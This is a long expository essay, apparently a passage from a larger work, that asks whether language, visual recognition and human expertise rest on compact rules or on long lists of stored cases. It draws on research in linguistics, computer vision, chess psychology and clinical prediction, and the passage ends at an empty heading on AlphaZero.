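Norvig estimates that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about a language, such as that people call an important football match *the big game* and not *the large game*. The speaker cannot have learned each fact separately, because a person of 30 has lived for about 950 million seconds and would have had to learn more than one fact per second since birth. Chomsky used similar arithmetic against statistical models, saying that a child cannot learn a billion parameters in 100 million seconds. Norvig answers that no one proposes learning parameters one at a time, because a single observation can adjust many of them. But if a speaker can learn many facts from one observation, those facts are related, and their shortest description should be much shorter than a list of them.

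*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) is the best-known argument for treating language as a list of particular cases. The title plays on an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who asked why simple formulas describe so much of physics. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argue that language may never have such formulas. An informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. The Brown Corpus of the 1960s contained a million words, while Google's 2006 collection drew on a trillion words and gave counts for every sequence of up to five words that occurred often enough. The collection was full of spelling mistakes and sentence fragments, but its size more than made up for them. For tasks such as translation and speech recognition, simple models with a great deal of data did better than elaborate models with less, because the data included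 so many of the particular cases that the rules missed.

The argument was right about the methods available in 2009. It does not follow that usage is a list of particular cases, because the elaborate models that lost were the ones people had managed to write. In 2016 a team at Google reduced the loss on a standard collection of about a billion words from 5.7 bits per word to 4.9. Their neural network had about a twentieth as many parameters as the previous best model, which relied on a huge table of word sequences. Much of that table must therefore have been redundant. A network with a billion parameters is still nothing like a page of rules, however, so usage appears far more compact than a table of sequences and far less compact than syntax as Chomsky describes it. (Text also carries facts about the world, which add to the length of any model that predicts it.)

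The spelling rule "I before E except after C" shows how hard it is to improve on counts. Norvig checked it against a trillion words and found that always writing *ie* would be right 79 percent of the time. Adding the exception for *c* makes the rule longer and lowers its accuracy to 75 percent, because of words such as *science*, *society* and *species*.

### Language models as evidence about grammar

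Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that the success of neural networks has changed the dispute. These models learn to produce grammatical text from examples, with no built-in universal grammar. He concludes that models can learn syntax from the statistics of text, and that they are serious theories of language because researchers can compare their predictions with what people do.

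Roni Katzir, a linguist, replied the same year that the models are poor theories because they do not properly separate whether a sentence is grammatical from how probable it is. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz also replied, stressing that children learn from several orders of magnitude less text than the models do. They compare using language models to understand human language with using aeroplanes to understand how birds fly. In their view, a scientific theory has to make predictions and also offer an explanation that people can interpret.

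Language models are strong evidence against the claim that no general learner could acquire syntax from text. They are much weaker evidence about the length of the grammar, because a network could make the same good predictions whether it had learned a compact set of rules, thousands of constructions, or both. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think that researchers can use language models to test ideas about how people learn and process language, and that the models support gradual, usage-based accounts but do not replace linguistic theory.

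### Languages that no one speaks

If explaining language means explaining which languages are possible, it matters whether impossible languages are harder for language models to learn. Chomsky and others have claimed that the models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They rewrote a collection of English text in different ways, trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, and measured the models' loss on 10,000 new sentences.

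| Change to the English text | Reversible? | Loss compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of each sentence in random order | No | Highest |
| Same fixed shuffle for all sentences of equal length | Yes | Second highest |
| Fixed shuffle within blocks of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Yes | Lower for smaller blocks |
| All even-numbered tokens, then all odd-numbered ones | Yes | Slightly higher |
| Sentence wholly or partly reversed | Yes | Slightly higher |
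| Verb ending four words or tokens after the verb | Yes | Almost equal |

The control, which was ordinary English or something very close to it, always had the lowest loss. Kallini and colleagues also found that the models predicted the displaced verb endings best when the ending directly followed the verb, worse when it came four tokens later and worst when it came four words later. Networks trained on each of the three versions developed the same method of carrying the subject's number forward to the place where the ending belonged. The control network had learned this almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the others.

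These differences don't measure compactness. Randomly shuffling ten different tokens adds about 22 bits of uncertainty to a sentence, so any model would do worse on it. But a reversible shuffle adds no uncertainty. A program could undo it, apply the best model of English, and get the same loss as that model gets on English. The shuffle takes only a short seed and a few lines of code to describe. GPT-2's difficulty with reversibly shuffled languages therefore reflects what GPT-2 learns easily. Kallini and colleagues suggest that it favours languages in which related words are close together, as they usually are in human languages.

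Hunter objects that the most important comparison has a confound. Linguists claim that human grammars refer to phrases and never count words. A test of this claim would compare a rule that places a verb's ending four words after the verb with a rule that places it after a phrase of similar length. In the control language, however, the ending comes right after the verb, so the control differs from the word-counting language in distance as well as in the kind of rule.

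*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the same approach to several languages and found no stable boundary. The models often learned the impossible version more easily than the real one, and the loss for each real language was closer to the losses for its own altered versions than to those for other real languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a reply to Futrell and Mahowald, concludes that models learn many impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are just more complex or random. For languages with a reversible shuffle, the second claim is true only if complexity means complexity for a particular learner. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages without measuring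 how many linguistic rules each one breaks.

Even if language models clearly preferred human languages, that would not explain very much. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) notes that engineers designed these models to learn human languages, so it would not be surprising if they learned those best. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) treats the question as a research programme, in which researchers could use different model designs to find out what makes a learner prefer the possible languages. Knowing that would come closer to an explanation in Chomsky's sense than a low loss on English does.

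### Networks trained to be short

Ordinary training rewards a network for good predictions, however long its solution is. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead searched for the network that gave the shortest two-part code, with the network itself as the model. They tested it on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one of these languages, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aaabbb*. A network can handle this language with one counter that goes up for each *a* and down for each *b*.

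The search found small networks that did this, and others that matched three groups of letters or added numbers. Many had perfect accuracy on the test strings. Because the networks were small enough to read, Lan and colleagues could also prove that they give the right answer for strings of any length.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) examined why ordinary training usually misses such solutions. For a simple formal language, the exactly correct network was an optimum when the objective was to minimize description length, but not under the usual training objectives, even with the standard penalties for large weights. The failure of an ordinarily trained network on long strings is therefore not evidence that the language lacks a short rule.

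The formal languages had a short rule by design and contained no idioms. English has a similar pattern in nested clauses, as in *the rat that the cat chased escaped*, where each new subject needs a verb later. A grammar with a counter allows any number of levels. Studies of texts have found that people hardly ever go beyond two or three levels, so a list of a few patterns would predict usage almost as well as the counter.

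## Symmetries and rare categories in vision

A cup is still a cup when it appears in a different part of a photograph, and a program can encode this rule once for all objects and positions. Object recognition therefore has a compact part, as syntax may be a compact part of language. But to name objects, a program also needs information about which shapes people call cups, which no symmetry provides.

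### What a convolution saves

A function f is equivariant under a group of changes if

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x)

for every input x and every change g in the group, where ρ(g) is the matching change to the output. If f marks the edges in a photograph and g shifts the photograph two pixels to the left, ρ(g) shifts the marks two pixels to the left. Naming an object requires invariance, so there ρ(g) should change nothing.

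Without this saving, a linear map from a 32 × 32 pixel image to an output of the same size computes each of its 1,024 output values as a weighted sum of all 1,024 pixels.

| What the map has to satisfy | Free weights |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 |
| Shifting the image shifts the output (with edges that wrap round) | 1,024 |
| Each output value also depends only on the 3 × 3 pixels around it | 9 |

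The last row describes a *convolution*, the basic operation of convolutional networks. At 16 bits per weight, it takes 144 bits instead of nearly 17 million. The first of the two reductions comes from symmetry, and the second comes from a separate assumption that nearby pixels are enough to detect simple patterns.

Other changes also keep an object's name the same, but they fit the definition less well. Every change in a group has an inverse, whereas shrinking a photograph destroys detail that enlarging it cannot restore. Dimming a lamp darkens all the pixels, but moving it also moves the shadows, and where they fall depends on the shapes in the scene. If turning a mug brings its handle into view, no function of the first photograph alone can produce the second, because the first did not show the handle. The symmetry is exact for the mug in space, but a camera records only part of the mug.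 Labels can also break a symmetry, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### Thirty-six shapes

The strongest compact theory of recognition starts from features that stay the same under most of these changes. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise objects as arrangements of at most 36 simple shapes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which he called *geons*. A viewer can tell geons apart by a few properties of their edges, such as whether they are straight or curved and whether they run parallel. These properties look the same from almost every direction, unlike an edge's apparent length, which changes as the viewer moves.

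In this theory, the visual system first extracts edges, then divides the object where its outline bends sharply inwards, identifies the geon in each part, and compares their arrangement with arrangements stored in memory. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc across the top makes a pail. Two or three geons are usually enough for quick recognition, even if something hides the rest.

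Biederman compared geons to phonemes, the roughly 44 sounds that make up every English word. Similarly, 36 geons can fill three places in 46,656 ways, before counting the different ways of joining them, which is enough for tens of thousands of categories.

Just as a list of 44 phonemes does not determine which words a language has, the geons do not determine which arrangements exist or what people call them. Those facts need a separate entry for each category. Each entry is short, since specifying three geons takes about 15.5 bits and their arrangement might take another 10, but if a person knows 30,000 categories, the whole list comes to about 765,000 bits.

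The theory has other gaps. Biederman limited it to objects with definite boundaries and thought that people recognise water, sand and snow mainly by colour and texture. Critics point out that an apple and a pear are easy to tell apart although neither has the edges and corners the theory relies on. He replied that geons are the preferred means of recognition and that a second process handles such cases. He also took edge extraction for granted, and noted that no existing system did it as well as people. The length of a program that gets from pixels to geons therefore remained unknown.

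Rival theories hold that people store objects much as they first saw them and match new images against these views. Biederman (2001) defended geons, arguing that their defining properties hardly change when an object rotates in depth. The outcome matters for description length because storing views takes several entries per object, while storing geon arrangements might take one. But geons can't distinguish two species of warbler, which have the same parts in the same places and differ in plumage.

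### How long the tail is

In *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014) plotted how often each kind of object occurs in a large collection of labelled scenes. The counts roughly followed a power law, with windows and people common and coffins and ziggurats rare. In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick found a similar tail of rare categories when they set out to label more than 1,000 categories in 164,000 photographs.

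There are rare cases within categories as well. Zhu and colleagues found that a few combinations of visible parts are common in photographs of buses and people, and many others are rare. They then built detectors out of many separate templates, which is close to a literal bag of heuristics. Car templates, each made from a single photograph, reached an average precision of 25 percent (100 is perfect). Retraining each template on the 50 photographs it matched best raised this to 42 percent. The same photograph could be used to train several templates, so templates for rare views were also trained on photographs of common views.

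This second tail need not make the description long. The shape of a bus and the rules of perspective determine how the bus looks from an odd angle, so a program with a three-dimensional model of it could generate all its views. But no comparable rules let a learner work out what a ziggurat looks like.

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, measured how many examples a network needs to learn a category. They took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on photographs from eBird, a website for birdwatchers. The table gives its accuracy on new photographs.

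| Photographs per species | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 40.0% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 87.3% | Too few photographs |

With 10,000 photographs per species, accuracy on 10 species reached 96 percent. Each tenfold increase in photographs cut the error by 41 to 65 percent. The network's convolutions and its training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies both helped it handle symmetries, but 10 photographs of a species were still far too few. With 100 photographs per species, the network was about as accurate on 1,000 species as on 10. Adding species did not make each one much harder to recognize, but each needed its own photographs. Van Horn and Perona estimated that eBird's members would need 100 years to collect 10,000 photographs of each of the top 2,000 species.

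They also tested whether more photographs of common species help a network recognise rare ones. Raising the number of photographs of 10 species from 10 to 10,000 each raised accuracy on the other 990, which kept 10 each, only from 33.2 to 34.8 percent. They concluded that hardly any knowledge carries over, but their supplementary results show more transfer. When 100 species had 1,000 photographs each instead of 10, accuracy on the other 900 rose from 34.0 to 38.6 percent, or from 35.0 to 50.9 percent if the common species were excluded from the possible answers. The network had learned features that help with rare birds, so the categories do share part of their description, but it tended to answer with the species it had seen most often in training.

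### Frequency and accuracy

Models trained on much larger collections show the same dependence on examples. CLIP models learn to match photographs with captions from the web, and can then classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of possible categories. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how often each occurred in the training data of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. They counted an occurrence only if the caption mentioned the concept and a tagging program also found it in the picture.

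Performance on a concept followed the formula

performance ≈ a + b log(frequency),

with a and b depending on the model and the test. If accuracy is 40 percent for concepts that occur 1,000 times and 50 percent for those that occur 10,000 times, reaching 60 percent takes 100,000 occurrences. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The frequencies in different collections were also strongly correlated, so the tail was not one collector's choice, though what people post on the web is not a fair sample of what exists.

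The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. In the bird experiment with 10 species, successive tenfold increases added 18, 15 and 7 points. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million examples most similar to the tests from a training set of 200 million, and the trend remained, so that similarity doesn't explain it. They didn't equalise the difficulty of the concepts, though, and rare concepts may also be hard for other reasons, since many of them are species that resemble one another.

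They then collected 130,000 photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, including wormsnakes and eggnog, for a test called *Let It Wag!*. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the larger models, whose accuracy on rare concepts rose by about 1.6 points for each point gained on ImageNet.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, because it changes how often rare concepts appear in training. Its model scored 6.1 percent higher on *Let It Wag!* than a comparison model and about the same on ImageNet, after training on about half as many examples in total. Frequency does seem to matter, but better accuracy on rare concepts does not require exponentially more data of every kind. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One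 Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, instead enlarged the whole dataset. At 100 billion examples, results on common Western-centred tests had mostly levelled off, while results on tests of cultural diversity still improved more substantially, which they attribute to better coverage of rare concepts.

Combinations of objects behave differently. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs whose objects had each occurred in a model's training data but never all together. When the models searched for the photograph that matched a caption, they did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted their success, so one rare object was enough to lower it. (Three of the five researchers had also worked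 on the 2024 study, so this is not a fully independent check.)

Their 945 nouns form about 446,000 pairs, but a model apparently doesn't need to store each pair separately. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the same saving with handwritten characters. It may not extend to relations between objects. A model can find a picture of a dog and a man without identifying which is chasing the other, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect that matching attributes to several objects will be harder to predict.

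### Whether to build symmetry in

Designers of vision models have partly moved away from building in symmetries, although scarce examples would seem to be a reason to build in every one they know. *Vision transformers*, which a team at Google introduced in 2020, cut an image into patches and must learn most of the spatial relations between them. They did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better after training on 300 million. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when both had similar amounts of computation, so the earlier result does not show that built-in symmetry becomes a handicap with more data. The CLIP models that Udandarao and colleagues tested included both designs, and in both, accuracy depended on how often a concept appeared in the training data.

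The clearest comparisons come from physics, where the symmetries are exact. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of network trained to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in space, provided that the direction of gravity turned with the scene. With the same amount of computation, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary one, and this held as the amount varied a thousandfold. By the paper's formula, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

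The equivariant network's advantage was even larger with little data, but it disappeared when the ordinary network trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data, a method called *data augmentation*. Brehmer and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind chose this method for AlphaFold 3, its system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, after finding no benefit in an equivariant design. They caution that they counted idealised operations, and that real training times for the same count could differ by a factor of ten.

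Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building rotational symmetry into a network grows with computation. Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on the atoms. The loss fell with computation as a power law, with an exponent of 0.14 for a network without built-in symmetry and 0.40 for the best equivariant network, which had it. At those exponents, halving the loss takes about 130 times as much computation without the symmetry and about 6 times as much with it. Data augmentation did not close this gap.

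Symmetry cannot be the whole reason. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's three equivariant designs are all equivariant to the same rotations, yet their exponents ranged from 0.17 to 0.40. The better designs also used richer geometric features. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh add that rotations make up only three of the roughly 3n dimensions of a molecule with n atoms, so the manifold explanation of scaling would predict a much smaller effect.

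These experiments measure how much a learner gains from symmetry, and the target is the same for every design. A few lines of code can specify the rotations, whether the code constrains the network or generates rotated copies of the data. Neither physics task included a long list of named categories, so neither could show how symmetry affects the learning of rare ones.

### Recognition without a list of names

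The bird and CLIP results suggest that symmetry reduces the number of examples a learner needs for each category, but not the number of categories. For example, symmetry places all the views of a ziggurat in one orbit, which never includes a window.

The best argument against this division is that recognition itself may be compact, and the long list of categories may belong to vocabulary. An automatic passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Its program contains no list of travellers, so it does not get longer when more people apply for passports. Similarly, a short procedure for judging whether two pictures show the same kind of thing, given an illustrated encyclopedia, could name any object in it. The improvement on rare birds from 35.0 to 50.9 percent is some evidence for this view, since what the network learned about 100 species helped it tell 900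 others apart.

If the task is to name objects, the encyclopedia still counts towards the length of the description. Whether one short procedure could make the comparisons is a harder question. Two photographs of the same face differ in much the same ways for everybody, but the differences that matter between birds vary from case to case. A male mallard has a green head and a female is mottled brown, yet some warblers of different species look far more alike than these two birds of the same species. A learner has to store such facts unless they follow from something more general, and nobody has counted them.

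## Stored patterns, search and simple formulas in human expertise

Expert birdwatchers have to memorize many facts about plumage because they cannot derive them from anything else. It is less obvious why chess players would need to memorize much, since the rules determine the value of every position. But many psychologists have argued since the 1970s that chess masters are strong mainly because they remember tens of thousands of patterns.

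The idea grew out of experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but the masters spent their time on better moves. After seeing an unfamiliar position from a real game for about five seconds, masters could also put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares from memory.

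### Real and shuffled positions

Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On real positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they shuffled the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master had no advantage on the shuffled boards, so his memory was not better in general.

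Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master remembered *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces remembered as single items. To identify the chunks, they timed players rebuilding each position and treated any pause of more than two seconds as the end of a chunk. Pieces within a chunk often defended each other or stood side by side, while pieces placed before and after a pause were related only slightly more often than chance would predict. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were of three types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

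In 1973, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a program called MAPP to estimate how many patterns a chess master has stored in memory. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the program took one prominent piece at a time, checked whether the group around it matched a stored pattern, and kept labels for at most seven groups. With about a thousand patterns, it recalled less than a master did, and Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000. People usually quote 50,000.

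The estimate is rough. In a later simulation, Gobet and Simon (1996, *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*) found that recall rose with the logarithm of the number of stored chunks. If ten times as many chunks add 20 percentage points to recall, a 5-point error in measuring recall changes the estimated number of chunks by a factor of 1.8.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the true number of chunks could be less than half as large if one chunk served for both colours and for different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players positions reflected from left to right, which doesn't change a position's value unless a player can still castle. Across these positions and others reflected both left to right and top to bottom, masters' recall fell from 77 to 63 percent. A program that stored every chunk with its exact location lost about as much as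 the players. The evidence about colour is weaker. Swapping the two sides made no reliable difference to the players, and the program, which also stored colours, lost only about 2 percentage points.

A program could apply left-right or colour symmetry in a line of code, so a chess master who memorises both versions of a pattern stores more than the game requires. Using left-right symmetry would shorten the master's library only a little in practice, because the king and queen start on different squares and mirrored patterns seldom arise. Storing a single entry for both colours could shorten it by up to half.

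### Larger patterns and leftover ones

Other findings did not fit the original theory. Masters can remember several positions shown one after another, and a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it hardly affects their recall. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* explains this with *templates*, which are large chunks with slots for details that vary. One template in their program fixed the squares of 13 pieces from a familiar opening and left slots for others, such as the white king and a rook. In the model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. Templates also save space, because one entry covers many positions that differ only in the slots.

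The theory predicts that masters should keep a small advantage in recalling shuffled positions, because a few familiar groups of pieces will occur by chance. Chase and Simon had too few players to detect this. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a master and a good club player, recalled about one more piece on shuffled positions and about five more on real ones.

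Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts in music, programming and other games have the same advantage in remembering scrambled material. Across 28 samples, the correlation between expertise and memory for this material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies. This favours theories in which experts store small patterns over theories in which they remember only the overall plan of a position, because scrambled material has no plan.

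### From a pattern to a move

In the theory, each chunk is also the condition of a rule, and recognising it brings a move, a plan or an evaluation to mind. For example, a column without pawns may suggest moving a rook there. The player imagines the move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and continues from there. Each rule is a heuristic, and together they form a bag of heuristics that directs a search.

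Memory tests provide little evidence about this second step. Gobet and Simon note that many different patterns may call for the same general response, such as an attack on the king. The list of responses could therefore be much shorter than the list of patterns.

Suppose a typical pattern has four pieces. Recording which pieces they are and where they stand takes about 34 bits, and recording a move by its first and last squares takes another 12. If we round the total up to 50 bits per pattern, 50,000 patterns take 2.5 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. That is roughly 100 times as much as a page of rules, but only about a fifty-thousandth of the space taken by a network with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The template above came from a version of the program with 300,000 chunks, which would take nearly 2 megabytes on the same assumptions. These estimates are for playing as masters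 do, mistakes included, and perfect play may take far more.

### How far ahead experts look

Holding thought that the theory underrated search. In 1982 he and Robert Reynolds showed 24 players partly randomised positions for eight seconds. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones, but they chose better moves when everyone had time to study them. Defenders of the theory can answer that familiar patterns may appear a few moves into the search, even if the starting position has none.

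Studies of chess played with less thinking time gave mixed results. Gobet and Simon found that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, performed only about 100 rating points below his usual level when he played several strong opponents at once. They concluded that his skill depended mostly on recognition. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later compared grandmasters' fast and slow games and found more serious errors in the fast ones, so the extra time for search does help.

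Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They chose a game of intermediate complexity because planning is difficult to measure in chess, and most laboratory tasks are too simple to require much of it. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by counting a few kinds of pattern, such as three in a row with room for a fourth, and looks further ahead from the most promising moves. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

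According to the model, stronger players planned more steps ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. Gobet and Waters (2023) say in *Searching for answers* that the study contributes to an important debate about whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search. Its results do not favour search alone, because the stronger players also overlooked fewer patterns. SciTechDaily attributes their better planning to faster and more accurate pattern recognition.

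This depth is inferred from a fitted model, though the model also predicted response times and eye movements. The model is short, and it describes much of how people play this game with a handful of pattern types and a search procedure, without anything close to 50,000 stored patterns. Chess could still need a large library, because its pieces move in different ways and far more kinds of pattern matter.

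### Expertise written as rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to write down experts' knowledge as rules that a computer could apply. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University, recommended treatments for serious bacterial infections. It had about 500 rules, each with a weight. According to one rule, an organism that is rod-shaped, does not hold a common laboratory stain and grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides* (weight 0.6). In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65 percent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 43 to 63 percent of those from individual members of Stanford's medical faculty.

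The library was small for such a result, but it covered only a narrow field, and a doctor had to enter the findings. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, partly because consultations were slow and nobody had settled who would be responsible for its mistakes.

John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation to work out which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. It had about 750 rules in 1980 and more than 6,000 by 1987, and its maintainers expected to change about half of them every year. Much of this growth came from new products, which made the task itself larger. The rules were also harder to maintain because they interacted, so a new rule could change when the old ones applied.

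Extracting the rules was also hard. Experts could usually say what they would do in a particular case, but often could not state a general rule, or stated one they did not follow, so programmers had to present case after case and ask for corrections. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called this process the bottleneck in building them. Experts may have had trouble because they relied on a library of patterns they could recognise but not list. But they could also have been following short rules they could not state. Few English speakers could state the short rule for pronouncing *-ed*, though they form past tenses easily.

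### Short formulas that match experts

In other fields, a one-line formula does at least as well as people with years of training. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as which prisoners would reoffend and which patients would respond to treatment. Simple statistical formulas did at least as well as clinicians in nearly all the studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas clearly did better in about half, and clinicians in only eight.

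Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the formulas do not need carefully chosen weights. One can put all the measurements on a common scale, give each a plus or minus sign, and add them up. He compared this method with human judgement on several problems, including these two. The numbers are correlations with the true outcome.

| Method | Grades of 90 graduate students | Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients |
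|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to the judge's own answers | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that these judges had a useful library. A formula that imitated a judge predicted better than the judge did, so what the judges added to their own simple formula was mostly error. With ten measurements, the equal-weights formula needs only ten bits for the signs, plus a line of code.

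Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues studied even shorter procedures. To decide which of two cities is larger, for instance, their rule *take the best* checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that distinguishes the cities. Across 20 problems of this kind, it was right 71 percent of the time on new cases, compared with 68 percent for standard regression. It used an average of 2.4 clues, while regression used every available clue, an average of 7.7.

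The results of these contests depend on how much data the methods have to learn from. Regression did slightly better than *take the best* on the cases used for fitting, which suggests that it had fitted chance features of a small sample. In Dawes's table, equal weights did better than fitted ones with 90 students, but fitted weights did clearly better with 861 patients. A short rule may therefore do better because there are too few examples to learn a longer one, even if the target has more detail than the short rule captures.

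### When detail is worth storing

A two-part code explains why a library of stored patterns can be useful in chess and nearly useless in predicting grades. A 50-bit pattern that identifies the right move among 32 saves 5 bits per use, so it makes up for its length after ten uses. A clinician's 50-bit pattern that raises the chance of a correct yes-or-no prediction from 50 to 60 percent saves only 0.03 bits per use, so it needs about 1,700 uses.

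Poor feedback makes this worse. A chess player learns within a few moves that a plan has failed, but a clinician may never find out what happened to a patient, and then cannot tell which remembered details were useful. Daniel Kahneman, who was sceptical of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied and admired it in firefighters, agreed in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people get enough practice with feedback.

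If most unexplained variation is noise, better learners with more information should not do much better either. In a 2020 study, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this by giving 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about some 4,000 families and asking them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, predicted only slightly better than a formula with four variables. However, 4,000 families may be too few to reveal rare patterns, and other information might have allowed better predictions.

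Formulas also miss rare exceptions. Meehl imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on most Fridays. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts who can overrule a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none, so often that their predictions are less accurate overall than the formula's.

A formula can be short even when the instructions for obtaining its inputs are long. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features and judged how severe each case was. Their overall judgements did not predict how long patients lived, but a one-line formula using their ratings of the features did. The doctors needed medical training to recognise those features under a microscope.

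### The limits of human memory and speed

People may also rely on stored patterns because they search slowly. De Groot's players examined at most a few dozen positions over several minutes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and could calculate many moves that a person has to recognise. The patterns a master has stored are therefore evidence about what a slow searcher with a good memory needs, and a faster searcher could manage with a shorter description of how to play.

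Human limits can also make a chess player's library of patterns too small for the task. Memorising 50,000 chunks at eight seconds each would take only about 110 hours, but a player first has to come across them in games or books, and Simon and Chase estimated that mastery takes around 10,000 hours of practice. Patterns that hardly ever occur in that time never enter anyone's library. For example, grandmasters who study the longest wins in seven-piece endings often cannot say what most of the moves are for.

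## Whether planning can be compact when knowledge is not

A chess master uses remembered patterns to find promising moves, but still has to imagine those moves and compare the resulting positions. This second step might be simple even if the store of patterns is large. A planner needs a goal, a model of the world that predicts the result of each action, a way to score the results, and a search procedure that uses these to choose an action. The search procedure could be a few lines of code and the same for every task, while the model and the scoring might contain millions of separate entries.

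### Minimax

*Minimax* is the classic search procedure for two-player games. The program tries every legal move, then every reply, and continues to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each player always chooses the move that is best for them. One line of Python is enough:

`def v(s,d): return score(s) if d==0 or over(s) else max(-v(play(s,m),d-1) for m in moves(s))`

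Here, s is a position, d is the number of moves left to look ahead (counting each player's moves separately), and v is the value of the position to the player whose turn it is. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. The line has 92 characters, or 736 bits. Three of the functions it calls, `over`, `play` and `moves`, contain the rules of the game. The fourth, `score`, estimates how good a position is.

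A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means scoring about 590 trillion positions. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million a second, that takes 34 days. A few more lines of code add *alpha-beta pruning*, which abandons a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move the program has already examined. If the program always examines the best move first, it scores only about 49 million positions, which takes a quarter of a second. If it always examines the worst move first, pruning saves nothing. The speed of the search therefore depends on knowledge of which moves are promising, which the short program does not contain.

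### What AlphaZero has to learn

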